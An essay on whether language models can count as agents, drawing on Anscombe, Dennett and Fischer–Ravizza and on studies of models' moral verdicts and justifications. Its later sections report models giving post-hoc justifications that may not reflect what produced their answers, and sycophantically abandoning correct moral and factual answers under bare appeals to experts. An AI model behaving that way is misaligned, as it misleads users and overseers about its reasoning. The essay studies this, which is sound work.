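# What grounds attributing agency to language models

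## What agents, judgments and reasons are, and how a model produces them

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text and produce new text in reply to a user's input. People consult them about facts and code, and increasingly about how to behave. If a user asks whether someone did wrong, a model will usually output a verdict, along with reasons if the user wants them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act. Being able to say that an act was wrong, and why, clearly shows that a person is an agent, but philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether outputting a verdict and reasons shows the same about a language model.

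In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave four language models, since replaced by newer ones, 2,939 stories from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a quarrel and strangers decide who was in the wrong. The prompt asked for a verdict and then a paragraph of explanation. In one story, a man wrote that his girlfriend often drank caffeine and then suffered debilitating anxiety. When she asked him to make her an Earl Grey, he asked whether she was sure and tried to nudge her out of it, and she felt judged. On one version of the story, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the man at fault because, according to its explanation, he was "overstepping boundaries" and being "paternalistic".

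The verdict is a judgment, and the considerations that support it are its justification. When a person judges, something also happens in their mind. The philosopher Pamela Hieronymi holds that people exercise a kind of mental agency whenever they settle the question of what to do or what to believe. Alfred Mele, writing about decisions, finds the agency in the person's intention to settle the matter. An observer of a model starts with only its output, and it is an open question whether anything in the model settled anything. An agent is a system whose behaviour counts as its own action, done in pursuit of goals and in light of how it takes things to be. What would justify concluding from the exchange about the tea that Claude is an agent in this sense?

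### Three senses of "ground"

What grounds attributing agency to a language model depends on the kind of ground in question. A constitutive ground makes a system an agent. An evidential ground is a sign that it is one. A practical ground makes it sensible to treat the system as an agent, whether or not it is one. Similarly, a parasite in the blood makes an illness malaria, fever and shivering are signs of it, and a doctor far from a laboratory may sensibly treat a patient for it before confirming the diagnosis.

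According to what philosophers call the standard theory, what makes a system an agent is inside it. A being can act intentionally if its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right events in the right way. In the tea example, the relevant facts are therefore about the network's states rather than the sentences on the screen: whether some state worked as a belief that the man had pressed his girlfriend, whether another worked as an aim, and whether the two together produced the verdict.

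A model's words may still be evidence that it is an agent. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) borrow cognitive science's distinction between performance and competence, and hold that performance is at best defeasible evidence of competence, meaning that further facts can cancel it. They recall Ned Block's thought experiment of a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up each reply in a giant table of all possible exchanges. Block's machine could output "paternalistic" at the right moment, and few people would call it an agent. Language models are not lookup tables, since they demonstrably produce text that was not in their training data. But the thought experiment shows that words alone don't settle the constitutive question of what makes something an agent.

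How to treat a model in practice is a separate question and can have a different answer. Whatever is going on inside Claude, the man might do well to argue with it much as he would with a friend, adding that his girlfriend was ill for two days last time and expecting the verdict to soften. Higher stakes can call for more caution. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) distinguishes relying on a machine from trusting it. On its account, if models were agents like us, people could leave them unsupervised, but if they merely have agent-like qualities, the fail-safes should stay. Someone could find the evidence for agency strong and still keep the fail-safes, as banks do with human employees.

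Daniel Dennett does not treat these questions as separate. On his view, the intentional stance (explaining and predicting a system by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it) is appropriate wherever it predicts well, and there is no further question about whether the system has agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this view leaves no obvious obstacle to artificial agents. Realists hold that agency requires the right internal states, and they find it far from obvious that artificial systems have them.

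### Cats, adults and people who can be blamed

Agency also comes in more than one kind. A cat has goal-directed agency. According to van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, it has some control over whether it claws the sofa or knocks a glass to the floor, but not over shedding hair. Its owners learn what it is likely to do and adjust their own behavior. An adult human also has goals, and can say what she did something for. Harry Frankfurt thought that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. For example, a person can want to be rid of a desire that moves her. Moral agency, which makes someone a fit target for blame, requires more than the ability to give reasons. A six-year-old who hits his brother can give a true and relevant reason, that his brother knocked down his tower, but his parents still won't blame him as they would an adult.

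Evidence for one of these is not evidence for the next. The cat's persistence with the glass is good evidence of a goal but no evidence about reasons. The boy's explanation shows that he can give reasons, but it doesn't settle how far he can be blamed.

When a person gives reasons, listeners assume the person has goals, because everyone they have heard give reasons had wants before learning to speak. Claude's explanation in the exchange about the tea has the same form, but Claude's goals are in doubt, and establishing them would require other evidence. Patrick Butlin's test, as Millière and Buckner report it, is whether a system is sensitive to the instrumental value of its outputs, so that it can learn to choose actions that help it reach a goal over several steps. Millière and Buckner think that many systems built around language models arguably pass. Butlin adds that having desires requires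 more than this, because designers specify most of these systems' goals. Leonard Dung prefers to score agency along several dimensions, and he finds that language models show goal-directedness but rank low on autonomy, since they act only when prompted.

Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil count a system as an agent only if its actions and goals always depend on its own history of learning and acting, its repertoire of possible actions and its surroundings. They concluded that the models of 2024 did not meet this threshold. Barandiaran and colleagues propose a stricter, biological test that requires metabolic self-maintenance. It counts bacteria as minimal agents but excludes artificial systems, even those that can discuss ethics at length. Tests this different can hardly be measuring the same thing, so any reported result should name the test used.

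The commercial phrase "AI agent" adds to the confusion. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, trace it to a weak definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, under which an agent is software that runs independently, communicates, reacts to its surroundings and takes the initiative. A program can meet this definition without giving a reason for anything. Wooldridge and Jennings also had a strong definition, which added capacities such as belief, intention and obligation, but AI researchers mostly abandoned it.

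### Reasons and mere causes

"Reason" needs as much care as "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of someone who vacuums early in the morning. The house needs cleaning today and she will have no time later, and these facts favour vacuuming now. She also knows that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She may believe she has both reasons but act on only one of them. If she vacuums out of spite, then annoying the neighbour is her motivating reason, the consideration for which she acts. Her lack of time later is still a good reason, and it is the one she will mention if he complains. Suppose she also slept badly and is irritable. The bad night helps to explain why she is vacuuming so early, but it is only a cause, because she never weighed it and it doesn't count in favour of vacuuming.

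The same distinctions apply to judgments. A justification can cite facts that really do favour the verdict while something else produced it, and it is then a rationalisation. (Davidson drew on cases with this structure to argue that a motivating reason has to be a cause of the action.)

The gap is visible in the exchange about the tea. The original post ended with the man asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models found no one at fault. When Van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced his question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four switched to blaming him. He treated his girlfriend the same way in both versions, so although his paternalism may well count in favour of blaming him, it cannot by itself explain why the verdict changed.

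The new sentence may have acted as a reason or as a mere cause. A careful judge might hold the man's self-assurance against him, in which case the sentence served as a consideration. Or it may have shifted the output the way a bad night's sleep makes someone irritable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva allow both readings for edits of this type. The shift could also be due to chance, since Claude's verdicts differed across three identical runs for about 6% of the dilemmas, but this is less likely because three models moved the same way.

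### How the text comes about

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that might come next:

P(tokenₙ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenₙ₋₁)

The system picks a token, adds it to the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back into the model. It uses this process to produce both a verdict and the explanation that goes with it.

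The model usually picks partly by chance, which is called sampling. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva set the randomness fairly low and gave each model every dilemma three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1% of cases, and DeepSeek V3 did so in 86.6%. A reader who sees one verdict is therefore seeing only one sample of what the model might say. If a model gives "at fault" a probability of 0.6 and "no one at fault" 0.4, about four in ten readers will see "no one at fault", probably with an explanation to match, and they won't be able to tell from the text that the probabilities were close.

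The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good conversation and on responses that people have ranked, so that it favours helpful, honest and harmless output. The people ranking responses see the text but not the computation behind it, so they can rank a merely convincing explanation as highly as a faithful one, meaning one that matches what produced the answer. This limits an explanation's value as evidence, but the explanation need not be empty. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because a system learned by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all it does.

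A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time, including the user's messages and the model's own earlier output. If a user asks "why?" after the model gives a verdict, the model computes its answer from text that already includes the verdict. Many recent models also write intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) describes the usual layout, in which special markers separate the trace from the answer that follows.

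### Which comes first, the verdict or the justification

Each token depends only on the tokens before it, so earlier text can influence later text but not the reverse. If a model states its verdict V before its justification J, it draws V from P(V | X) and then J from P(J | X, V), where X is the prompt. If it states the justification first, it draws J from P(J | X) and then V from P(V | X, J).

When the verdict comes first, the expression that yields V does not include J. Claude answered in that order, so writing the words "overstepping boundaries" did not influence its verdict. The consideration behind those words might have, because the man's conduct was in the prompt and the network could have responded to it while computing V, then described it in J.

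Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked models to explain before giving a verdict instead of after. Across 100 unedited dilemmas, 22.8% of the verdicts changed, from 13% for Claude to 30% for Qwen 2.5. The rate for ordinary dilemmas is probably lower, because the sample contained equal numbers of the four main verdicts and so overrepresented the unstable ones. Explaining first may not account for all the changes either, because the models were sensitive to rearrangement in general. When the researchers kept the verdict first and only moved their instructions into the system message, a separate slot for standing instructions, 22.5% of the verdicts changed. *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) found that order made little difference in another setting. It compared the passages that models picked out as evidence when they explained first and when they explained last, and the overlap averaged 0.87 on a scale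 where 1 means identical sets. In either order, the prompt comes before both the verdict and the justification and influences both.

Even when a model gives its justification before its answer, the justification may not determine the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity at the last token before the reasoning began. On most tasks, the classifiers predicted the final answer with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pushing the activity along the direction the classifier had found often changed the answer, so the early signal helped determine it.

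However, *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) concludes that two small Qwen models do compute towards the answer as they write. The experiment stopped the models after each step of a school mathematics problem and demanded an immediate answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) used an artificial puzzle that takes two steps to solve. A classifier reading the model at the end of the prompt recovered the eventual answer 17.8% of the time, against a chance rate of 18.0%. This failure to find a signal comes from one classifier and covers only puzzles that the model got right. Still, these results together suggest that, depending on the task, some answers are more or less in place before the reasoning starts and others need the steps. It is hard to tell from arithmetic and puzzles which kind a moral verdict is.

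Diffusion language models are an exception to the one-way rule because they do not write from left to right. They start with every position blank and fill in the whole text over many passes, so a verdict near the end can take shape before the justification above it. In *Reasoning or Rationalization?*, Devasier (2026) had one such model, LLaDA-8B, check factual claims. It settled on its verdict within the first few passes, even when the prompt asked for the justification first. When Devasier held the verdict back until 90% of the justification was in place, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.9% because errors in the justification overrode correct verdicts.

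With ordinary models too, a reader who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the verdict came before the reasons. The answer may open with "he was at fault" and then explain why, but if the model wrote a reasoning trace first, the considerations may already have appeared there, before the verdict.

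## The view that agency rests on the link between judgments and justifications

One way to approach the exchange about the tea is to examine how Claude's verdict and its explanation depend on each other. A person seems to be making up his own mind if he can say why he blames someone, and blames that person less when those reasons turn out to be weak. Philosophers of action developed versions of this idea long before any machine could hold a conversation. In 2024, two researchers from Paris tested it on GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

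### Anscombe's question "why?"

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, defined intentional actions as those to which the question "why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the person's reason for acting. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, contrasts this with asking for evidence or a cause. When someone reports that the cafeteria is serving french fries and a friend asks why, "that's what the sign said" gives evidence. When the lights go out, "we blew a fuse" gives a cause. When a man suddenly leaves a lecture and goes back to his office, "he needed more coffee" gives his reason.

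Anscombe's question "Why?" doesn't apply to a woman who didn't know she was humming, or to someone whose leg jerks as she falls asleep, and neither has a reason to offer. But a man who says he was doodling "for no particular reason" accepts that he was doing it on purpose, so Anscombe counts the doodling as intentional. She doesn't require a reason for every action, but she holds that if "for no particular reason" were the only answer anyone ever gave, there would be no such question and no intentional action.

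In *Actions and questions*, O'Brien describes this approach as strikingly social. It starts from what people can ask one another, whereas many later theories start from mental states and their effects. That makes it attractive for language models, because anyone can ask a model "why?" but hardly anyone can read its internal states.

Applying Anscombe's question to a verdict takes an extra step, though. If a user asks Claude why the man was at fault, Claude answers with facts about the man. Those facts support the claim that he was at fault, but they don't give Claude's purpose in making it. Anscombe's question would be "why did you tell me that?" Treating the first question as a test of agency requires something like Hieronymi's view that settling a question is itself an exercise of agency.

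Being able to answer is also neither necessary nor sufficient on Anscombe's account. She ascribes intentions to animals, which can't answer. People who do answer can be wrong. Speaks argues that self-deception is a counterexample to her account, because a self-deceived person acts intentionally without knowing why. Anscombe imagined a man who knowingly pumps poisoned water into a house and says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. By her criterion, his answer means that he didn't poison the household intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) instead counts him as poisoning the household intentionally, even though he didn't want to harm anyone. If that is right, a speaker can sincerely give a reason that covers only part of what he is doing.

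### The robot and the dishes

Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, applied the idea to machines. On his account, behaviour is an action if it has both a mechanical explanation, which cites biology, circuits or an algorithm, and an explanation that cites the reasons the agent gives for it. A mosquito's bite has only the mechanical kind, since it would be unreasonable to suppose that the mosquito thought about its hunger and chose a victim. A hiccup also has only the mechanical kind, but a person who holds her breath to stop the hiccups has a reason, because she has often heard that it works. The reason needn't be good, as long as it is coherent enough to explain what she did.

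Hooker then imagines a household robot that has not done the dishes. When its owner asks why, the robot replies that its joints are starting to rust and washing dishes would make it worse. When she asks how it knows, it says that a mechanic found the rust at a checkup and advised it to stay away from water until he could apply a protective coating. Hooker says that if the owner can routinely have conversations like this with the robot, she can rationally regard it as an agent, even if she knows its program well enough to predict everything it does.

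The owner can also test the robot's claim about rust. Once the mechanic has applied the coating, the robot should go back to washing up. If it still refuses and now complains about the noise of the plates, she has good grounds to doubt that rust was ever the reason. Conversation alone is weak evidence of what Hooker calls reason responsiveness, because a robot could produce a fluent excuse for anything.

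Hooker also argues that unethical behaviour is not action at all. Someone who lies for convenience relies on a policy that would defeat itself if everyone followed it, so on his view the liar's reasons are incoherent and can't explain the lie. This claim is hard to accept, because people blame liars for what they chose to do, but Hooker's account of the robot doesn't depend on it.

### Bonnay and Enguehard's experiment

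Bonnay and Enguehard (2024), in *The moral reasoning of LLMs*, a talk at a workshop in Göttingen, applied the idea to an actual model, starting from the claim that the ability to justify one's judgments and actions is part of being a moral agent. They proposed asking a model directly why it says what it says, rather than studying its behaviour from outside. They wanted to know whether its judgments matched people's, whether it responded to arguments, and whether its justifications could count as motives or were only rationalisations.

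They used seven scenarios:

- A man buys a dead chicken every week, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it.
- A woman cuts up her old American flag and cleans her bathroom with the rags.
- Heinz steals medicine for his dying wife.
- Someone at a medical school eats a piece of a corpse.
- Two relatives share an incestuous kiss.
- A family eats its dog after a car accident.
- A son breaks a promise to his dying mother that he would visit her grave.

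The chicken and flag examples come from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's work on moral dumbfounding. *Reasons or Rationalisations* describes moral dumbfounding as maintaining that an act is wrong without having reasons that apply to it.

In the first task, the prompt described GPT-4 as a graduate student taking part in a study. GPT-4 had to score how wrong each act was from 0 to 100 and justify the score. It gave the chicken case 95. Its justification was that the man had violated social taboos, shown a lack of respect for himself and the animal, and risked food poisoning, although he had done no direct harm to another person. Bonnay and Enguehard found that GPT-4 judged the scenarios more severely than humans did, but that its scores correlated strongly with the human scores (p < 0.005). If they used the standard test, a p-value that low from seven scenarios implies a correlation coefficient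 of about 0.9 or more, out of a maximum of 1.

The second task gave the model an argument against its first judgment and asked for a new score. For the chicken, the argument was that the behaviour was gross but harmed no one. The score fell to 89, and in the new justification GPT-4 accepted that the lack of a victim made the act slightly less unethical but repeated most of its other objections. For the flag, the argument was that the act was more unethical because many citizens hold the flag sacred and visitors could take offence at seeing it in pieces. Bonnay and Enguehard report that the scores always moved in the right direction.

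In the third task, Bonnay and Enguehard prompted the model to act as a renowned sociologist, gave it a justification from an earlier task and asked it to infer the corresponding score. They did this with both the original justifications and those the model had written after receiving the counter-argument. In both cases the predicted scores correlated highly with the actual ones. They concluded that the model was coherent in how it weighed moral arguments.

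Bonnay and Enguehard conclude cautiously that models, like people, can provide judgments and justifications, and that "our approach to them as agents arguably at least partly" rests on the connection between the two. This is a claim about how people approach models, and it leaves open whether the models are agents. The workshop's organisers had raised both questions in their call for papers, PhilEvents' *Agency and Intentions in AI* (2024), which asked whether language models are a unique kind of agent and how to understand the human tendency to treat them as agents. Bonnay and Enguehard's closing sentence mainly addresses the second question. Their opening claim goes further by making justification partly constitutive of moral agency, but they don't say what else constitutes it.

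### Fit, movement and recoverability

The three tasks imply three conditions on the link between a verdict V and a justification J.

- **Fit:** J supports V. If Claude had listed only points in the man's favour and then blamed him, its answer would lack fit.
- **Movement:** when someone offers a new argument, V shifts in the direction that the argument supports, and by an amount that suits its strength.
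- **Recoverability:** a reader who sees J without V can work out roughly what V was.

A judgment and its justification can be linked in some ways but not others. A model might explain every verdict by saying that the case raises difficult issues of respect and autonomy. This explanation is consistent with both "at fault" and "no one at fault", so it passes a lenient test of fit, but nobody could infer the verdict from it. A dogmatist's reasons do support his verdict, and anyone who hears them knows what he thinks, but no argument ever changes his mind.

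A speaker who meets all three conditions is worth arguing with. But the conditions don't establish that J produced V, because they concern relations between pieces of text, and a system could satisfy them while something else generated both. This would trouble Anscombe less than Davidson, because she thought that setting out someone's practical reasoning describes an order among the things he does and wants, without implying anything about what goes on in his mind at the time.

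### Weaknesses in the experiment

Seven scenarios are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. At 95% confidence, a correlation of 0.9 from seven points is compatible with a true value from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. A later study, *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025), covers more than 600 trolley problems and criticizes earlier attempts to draw inferences from only a handful of dilemmas. Psychologists have discussed Heinz and Haidt's stories for decades, so GPT-4's training data probably included accounts of how people judge them. This weakens Bonnay and Enguehard's suggestion that the agreement is notable because such cases might have seemed too strange for training on human preferences to cover.

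Bonnay and Enguehard warn that the human and machine numbers measure different things. The human figure is the percentage of people who think that someone doing the act should be stopped, while GPT-4's figure rates how wrong the act is. Suppose everyone thinks the son did something fairly bad by not visiting the grave, but nobody thinks he should be stopped. The human figure would be 0, while a model that agreed with everyone might output 50. The two sets of numbers can still rise and fall together, so their correlation is informative, but they are much weaker evidence that GPT-4 is more severe than people.

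The test of movement has no control, such as asking GPT-4 to score each case again after a remark with no argument in it. Every counter-argument opposed the model's first judgment, so the scores would move in the expected direction whether GPT-4 responded to the argument or gave way to any disagreement. Chance is a less likely explanation if all seven scores moved as expected, since seven coin flips would all match a prediction only about once in 128 tries. But a score of 95 has little room to rise, so a fall was more likely from the start.

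Recoverability has the most problems. The same model wrote the justifications and predicted the scores, so any habits of phrasing it has would help it predict them, whether or not the reasons carried the information. The justification for the chicken verdict also describes the act, so a model reading it could ignore the reasons and judge the act afresh. Worse, in the revised justification the model writes that it is keeping "a very high score" and has reduced it slightly, which is enough for anyone to guess a score near 90.

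A better version would delete every mention of the score from the justifications and give them to human readers or a different model. It could also collect justifications of the same act, written to support scores of 30, 60 and 90, and check whether readers can tell which score each one supports. Because the act would be the same each time, only the reasons could help them guess.

The talk is available as slides about a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and no full paper seems to have followed. Other work has taken up similar scenarios, including *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?*, which includes GPT-5. Bonnay and Enguehard's results are best read as a pilot showing that one model could meet loose versions of all three conditions on familiar cases.

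### Responding to reasons

Philosophers of moral responsibility have a more exact account of what this movement should look like. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter first published in 1998, Fischer and Ravizza (2012) develop the idea of guidance control, the kind of control they think responsibility requires. Todd and Tognazzini (2008) give the finished definition in *A Problem for Guidance Control*: an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action issues from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. "Mechanism" here means the way the action comes about, such as ordinary deliberation.

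To test whether a mechanism is responsive to reasons, we hold it fixed and ask what would happen if the reasons were different. Suppose a woman buys a $50 ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Had it cost $5 million, she would presumably have recognised a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if she would have recognised such a reason at $5 million and not at $6 million, something would be wrong with her grasp of reasons. Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, meaning that her recognition of sufficient reasons must follow an understandable pattern and include some moral reasons.

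They require much less of reactivity, their term for the ability to act on a reason once the agent has recognised it. There need only be one possible scenario in which she recognises a sufficient reason to do otherwise and does otherwise because of it. They think a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

In GPT-4's revised answer about the chicken, the remark that there was no victim looks like receptivity and the six-point drop looks like reactivity, but one case doesn't establish a pattern. If harmlessness counts in favour of the man with the chicken, it should also count in favour of the woman with the flag, and an irrelevant remark about the weather should not change either score. A model that lowered its score when told that no one was harmed, then raised it again when told that no one was harmed or even upset, would be like the buyer who refuses to pay $5 million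 but agrees to pay $6 million.

Todd and Tognazzini argue that an agent can respond well to reasons overall and still be unable to recognise a particular one. They imagine Tony, who can recognise anyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. He slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony seems to satisfy the definition because he responds to so many other reasons, yet it is hard to blame him for missing a reason he couldn't recognise. They suggest also requiring that the agent can recognise the reason that is actually present. Language models could easily have similar gaps. A model might respond well to arguments about harm and badly to arguments about promises, and an average over many scenarios would not show the difference.

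Holding the mechanism fixed in a model is also harder than it sounds. The network's parameters stay the same from one prompt to the next, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that merely moving the instructions can change the verdict. An experimenter who changes the role, the layout and the argument together can't tell which of them changed the verdict. The December 2024 talk *Towards Artificial Practical Reasoning in LLMs* asked whether models are sensitive "in the right way" to changes in the facts that give reasons. Most of the difficulty is in establishing that the sensitivity is of the right kind.

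Fischer and Ravizza were describing responsibility, which requires more than agency. They also require that the mechanism producing the behaviour be the agent's own, because secret brain stimulation or brainwashing could produce behaviour that responds to reasons. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, gives the example of *The Manchurian Candidate*, in which other people have tampered with a man's practical reasoning. A language model gets all its dispositions from training by others, so it is unclear how it could satisfy this requirement.

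### Arguments and mere pressure

A user who replies "are you sure?" objects without giving a reason, so comparing the effect of this reply with that of a real argument would isolate what the argument contributes. Suppose the chicken score falls from 95 to 90 after "are you sure?" and to 89 after the point about harm. Only one of the six points in the second drop could then be credited to the argument.

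Models do often change their answers under pressure without being given an argument. Researchers use "sycophancy" for the tendency to agree with what a user seems to prefer, whether or not it is accurate. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) traces work on sycophancy back to 2023, when Perez and colleagues, among others, documented it in several families of models. That research mostly measured how often models followed misleading pressure. Kim and Flanigan also measured how often models followed pressure towards the right answer, since a model that never changes its answer is no better at responding to reasons than one that always does.

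They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. They then added a sentence claiming that experts, or most people, favoured one of the answers, without explaining why. For the moral questions they took the correct answers from ETHICS, a published set of labelled cases, and they don't treat its labels as objective moral truth. Their measure of selectivity is a ratio:

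A = BCR / HCR

BCR is the share of wrong answers that a model corrects when the added sentence favours the right answer. HCR is the share of right answers that it abandons when the sentence favours a wrong answer. A ratio of BCR to HCR above 1 means the model follows helpful pressure more readily than harmful pressure.

With the most strongly worded sentences, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong factual answers and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones. The nine ratios averaged 1.58, although three models had ratios below 1. On moral questions, the two rates were almost equal, at 36.8% and 37.1%, and the ratios averaged 1.04. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models are insensitive to the direction of moral pressure.

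The equal rates may show less than this. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the moral labels only 50.3% of the time, about the rate expected by chance, and even GPT-4o agreed only 48.6% of the time. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, then "right" and "wrong" divide those answers more or less at random. In both groups the added sentence opposes whatever the model first answered, so the two rates should be about equal even if the model has a consistent moral outlook of its own. Kim and Flanigan checked that the greater vulnerability of moral answers was not just due to ambiguous items or low confidence, but those checks don't remove the problem with the ratio.

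Still, it matters that a sentence with no argument in it overturned more than a third of moral answers on average. The rates varied widely between models and changed when Kim and Flanigan asked for brief reasoning before the answer or told the models to judge independently of what others think.

| Model | Answer only | Reasoning first | Told to judge independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 34.1% | 3.6% |
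| GPT-4o-mini | 68.2% | 48.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 10.4% | 31.3% | 0.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.5% | 90.7% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36.0% | 51.5% | 29.1% |
| Average of all nine | 37.1% | 50.7% | 16.3% |

*Share of moral answers matching the label that each model abandoned under strong misleading pressure.*

Asking for reasons made most of the models more likely to give in to pressure, which is awkward for a view that ties agency to reason-giving. Kim and Flanigan read 500 of the reasoning texts in which a model had given in. On factual questions, 34.8% of them reached the correct conclusion and then gave the other answer, so the verdict didn't fit the reasoning. On moral questions, only 16.0% did this. In 81.6%, the pressure had affected the reasoning itself, and the model never reached a correct conclusion. The verdict in such a case can fit its justification, and a reader could probably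 recover it from the justification, even though the model changed its answer because of a remark about what experts think. Checking for fit and recoverability therefore can't expose a model that yields to pressure. Detecting one requires a test that compares how arguments and pressure change its verdicts.

An expert's opinion may be more than mere pressure. A sensible person who learns that most specialists disagree with her has some reason to think again, even if she doesn't know their arguments. In a different setting, Anscombe thought that the line between a reason and a mental cause is not always sharp, and one of her examples was "I put it down because he told me to". Some of the changes that Kim and Flanigan count as compliance may therefore be reasonable deference. But deference to experts should depend on whether they are likely to know better, and it is hard to see why deference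 should grow when a model reasons first.

Emotion is a clearer case of influence without argument. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that used prompts to induce emotions in seven models. The models rated acts as more acceptable under positive emotions and less acceptable under negative ones. The effect reversed up to 20% of yes-or-no moral judgments. More capable models were less susceptible. Kim and Flanigan, who measured capability by accuracy on the factual questions, found no such trend for moral pressure.

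Most of the models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested turned against the man in the tea story when he insisted on his innocence, so models aren't simply agreeable. GPT-4o also kept nearly 87% of its label-matching moral answers under strong pressure when it answered directly. This result makes it less likely that Bonnay and Enguehard's GPT-4 would have reversed its verdict on the chicken after a bare objection. But it is weak evidence about a six-point slide, because a 0-to-100 scale registers small concessions that a choice between two answers hides. Kim and Flanigan leave more natural user objections, spread over several turns, to future work, and all nine of their models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

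Some philosophers would deny that changing judgments in response to argument is enough for agency, even in a clean experiment. Monti's *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* draws on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communication, in which a proper communicative agent reflects on the norms it acts by and can reorient itself. Monti holds that chatbots adapt to what users write without doing this. Part of his objection is testable. If an argument leads GPT-4 to count harmlessness in the chicken man's favour, a researcher can raise the corpse or the kiss later in the same conversation, without repeating the argument, and see whether harmlessness still counts. Monti's description is the better one if it doesn't, but if it does, the model has at least applied a standard consistently, though Monti could still reply that it never reflected on that standard.

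## The view that an explainable pattern of behaviour is enough

Most people who watch a cat stalk a bird will say that it wants the bird and is trying not to be seen, even though the cat has never reflected on a norm and can't tell anyone why it is crouching. Ascribing these states to the cat lets them predict that it will freeze if the bird looks up. Philosophers who follow Daniel Dennett hold that having beliefs and desires consists in being predictable in this way, so a language model could have them in the same sense as a cat.

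Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, sets out Dennett's method before applying it to chatbots. Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of physics to its parts. From the design stance, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, as we do when we rely on an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, we work out what the system ought to believe, given what it can perceive and what has happened to it, and what it ought to want, given its needs. We then predict that it will act rationally on those beliefs and desires. For example, we would predict that a dehydrated animal that can see a pond will go to the water, unless it has seen a predator there. We can predict where the animal will go this way, but not how fast or by which path.

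Interpretationism is the view that to have beliefs and desires is to be well interpretable as having them. Dennett wrote that anything whose behaviour can be predicted well by attributing beliefs and desires to it is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He thought a good interpreter picks out a pattern that is really there, so whether a system has beliefs is not just up to the interpreter. But he required nothing in particular inside the system, whereas the standard theory of action requires inner states that cause behaviour in the right way.

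### Thermostats, chess programs and chatbots

An obvious objection is that this view counts too many things as agents. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees and believing that it is colder than that. Dennett was willing to treat a thermostat as a very simple intentional system, but he held that we should take the intentional stance only where it gives predictive power we can't feasibly get otherwise, and that we should ascribe no more detailed beliefs than prediction requires. A thermostat can't tell a room from a fish tank, so at most it believes that some unspecified thing has too much or too little of some unspecified property. Even that belief seems unnecessary, because "the heating comes on below 20 degrees" already predicts everything the thermostat does.

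People who accept the same test disagree about whether chess programs are agents. According to Frankish, a player facing one has to ask whether it is after her bishop, because she has no other practical way to predict its moves. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, replies that we can describe the program as a function from each position to the next, without mentioning goals, so we don't need to call it an agent. His reply works better for a simple program than a strong one, because nobody can work out a strong program's function during a game. List also accepts calling a system an agent when its complexity makes other explanations infeasible in practice. He concedes that if the only way to state the function is "choose the move that scores highest on the program's objective", the description may still involve a goal.

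Frankish tried the test on ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has since replaced. He asked where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said no, and it said the bride was in Berdychiv too. When he asked where Sally should go to see the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, it answered Berdychiv.

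From the design stance, we can predict that ChatGPT will give suitable replies, but not which town it will name. A rule such as "it outputs 'Berdychiv' when asked where Balzac married" covers only one of the four questions. If we ascribe to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, along with some ordinary beliefs about weddings, we can predict the gist of all four answers. The ascription therefore helps us predict more than the alternatives do, at least for that conversation. In another trial, ChatGPT said Paris.

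Ascribing beliefs works less well for some moral verdicts. If GPT-4o-mini answers that an act is wrong and we ascribe that belief to it, we should expect it to keep its answer under pressure. But when Kim and Flanigan added a strongly worded appeal to experts or popular opinion, it gave up about two-thirds of its label-matching answers. The rule "it gives whatever answer the added sentence supports" was right about twice as often, without assuming any moral belief. We could keep the belief and also ascribe a strong desire to defer, but in this experiment that predicts nothing beyond what the rule does. The rule fails for GPT-4o, which mostly kept its answers.

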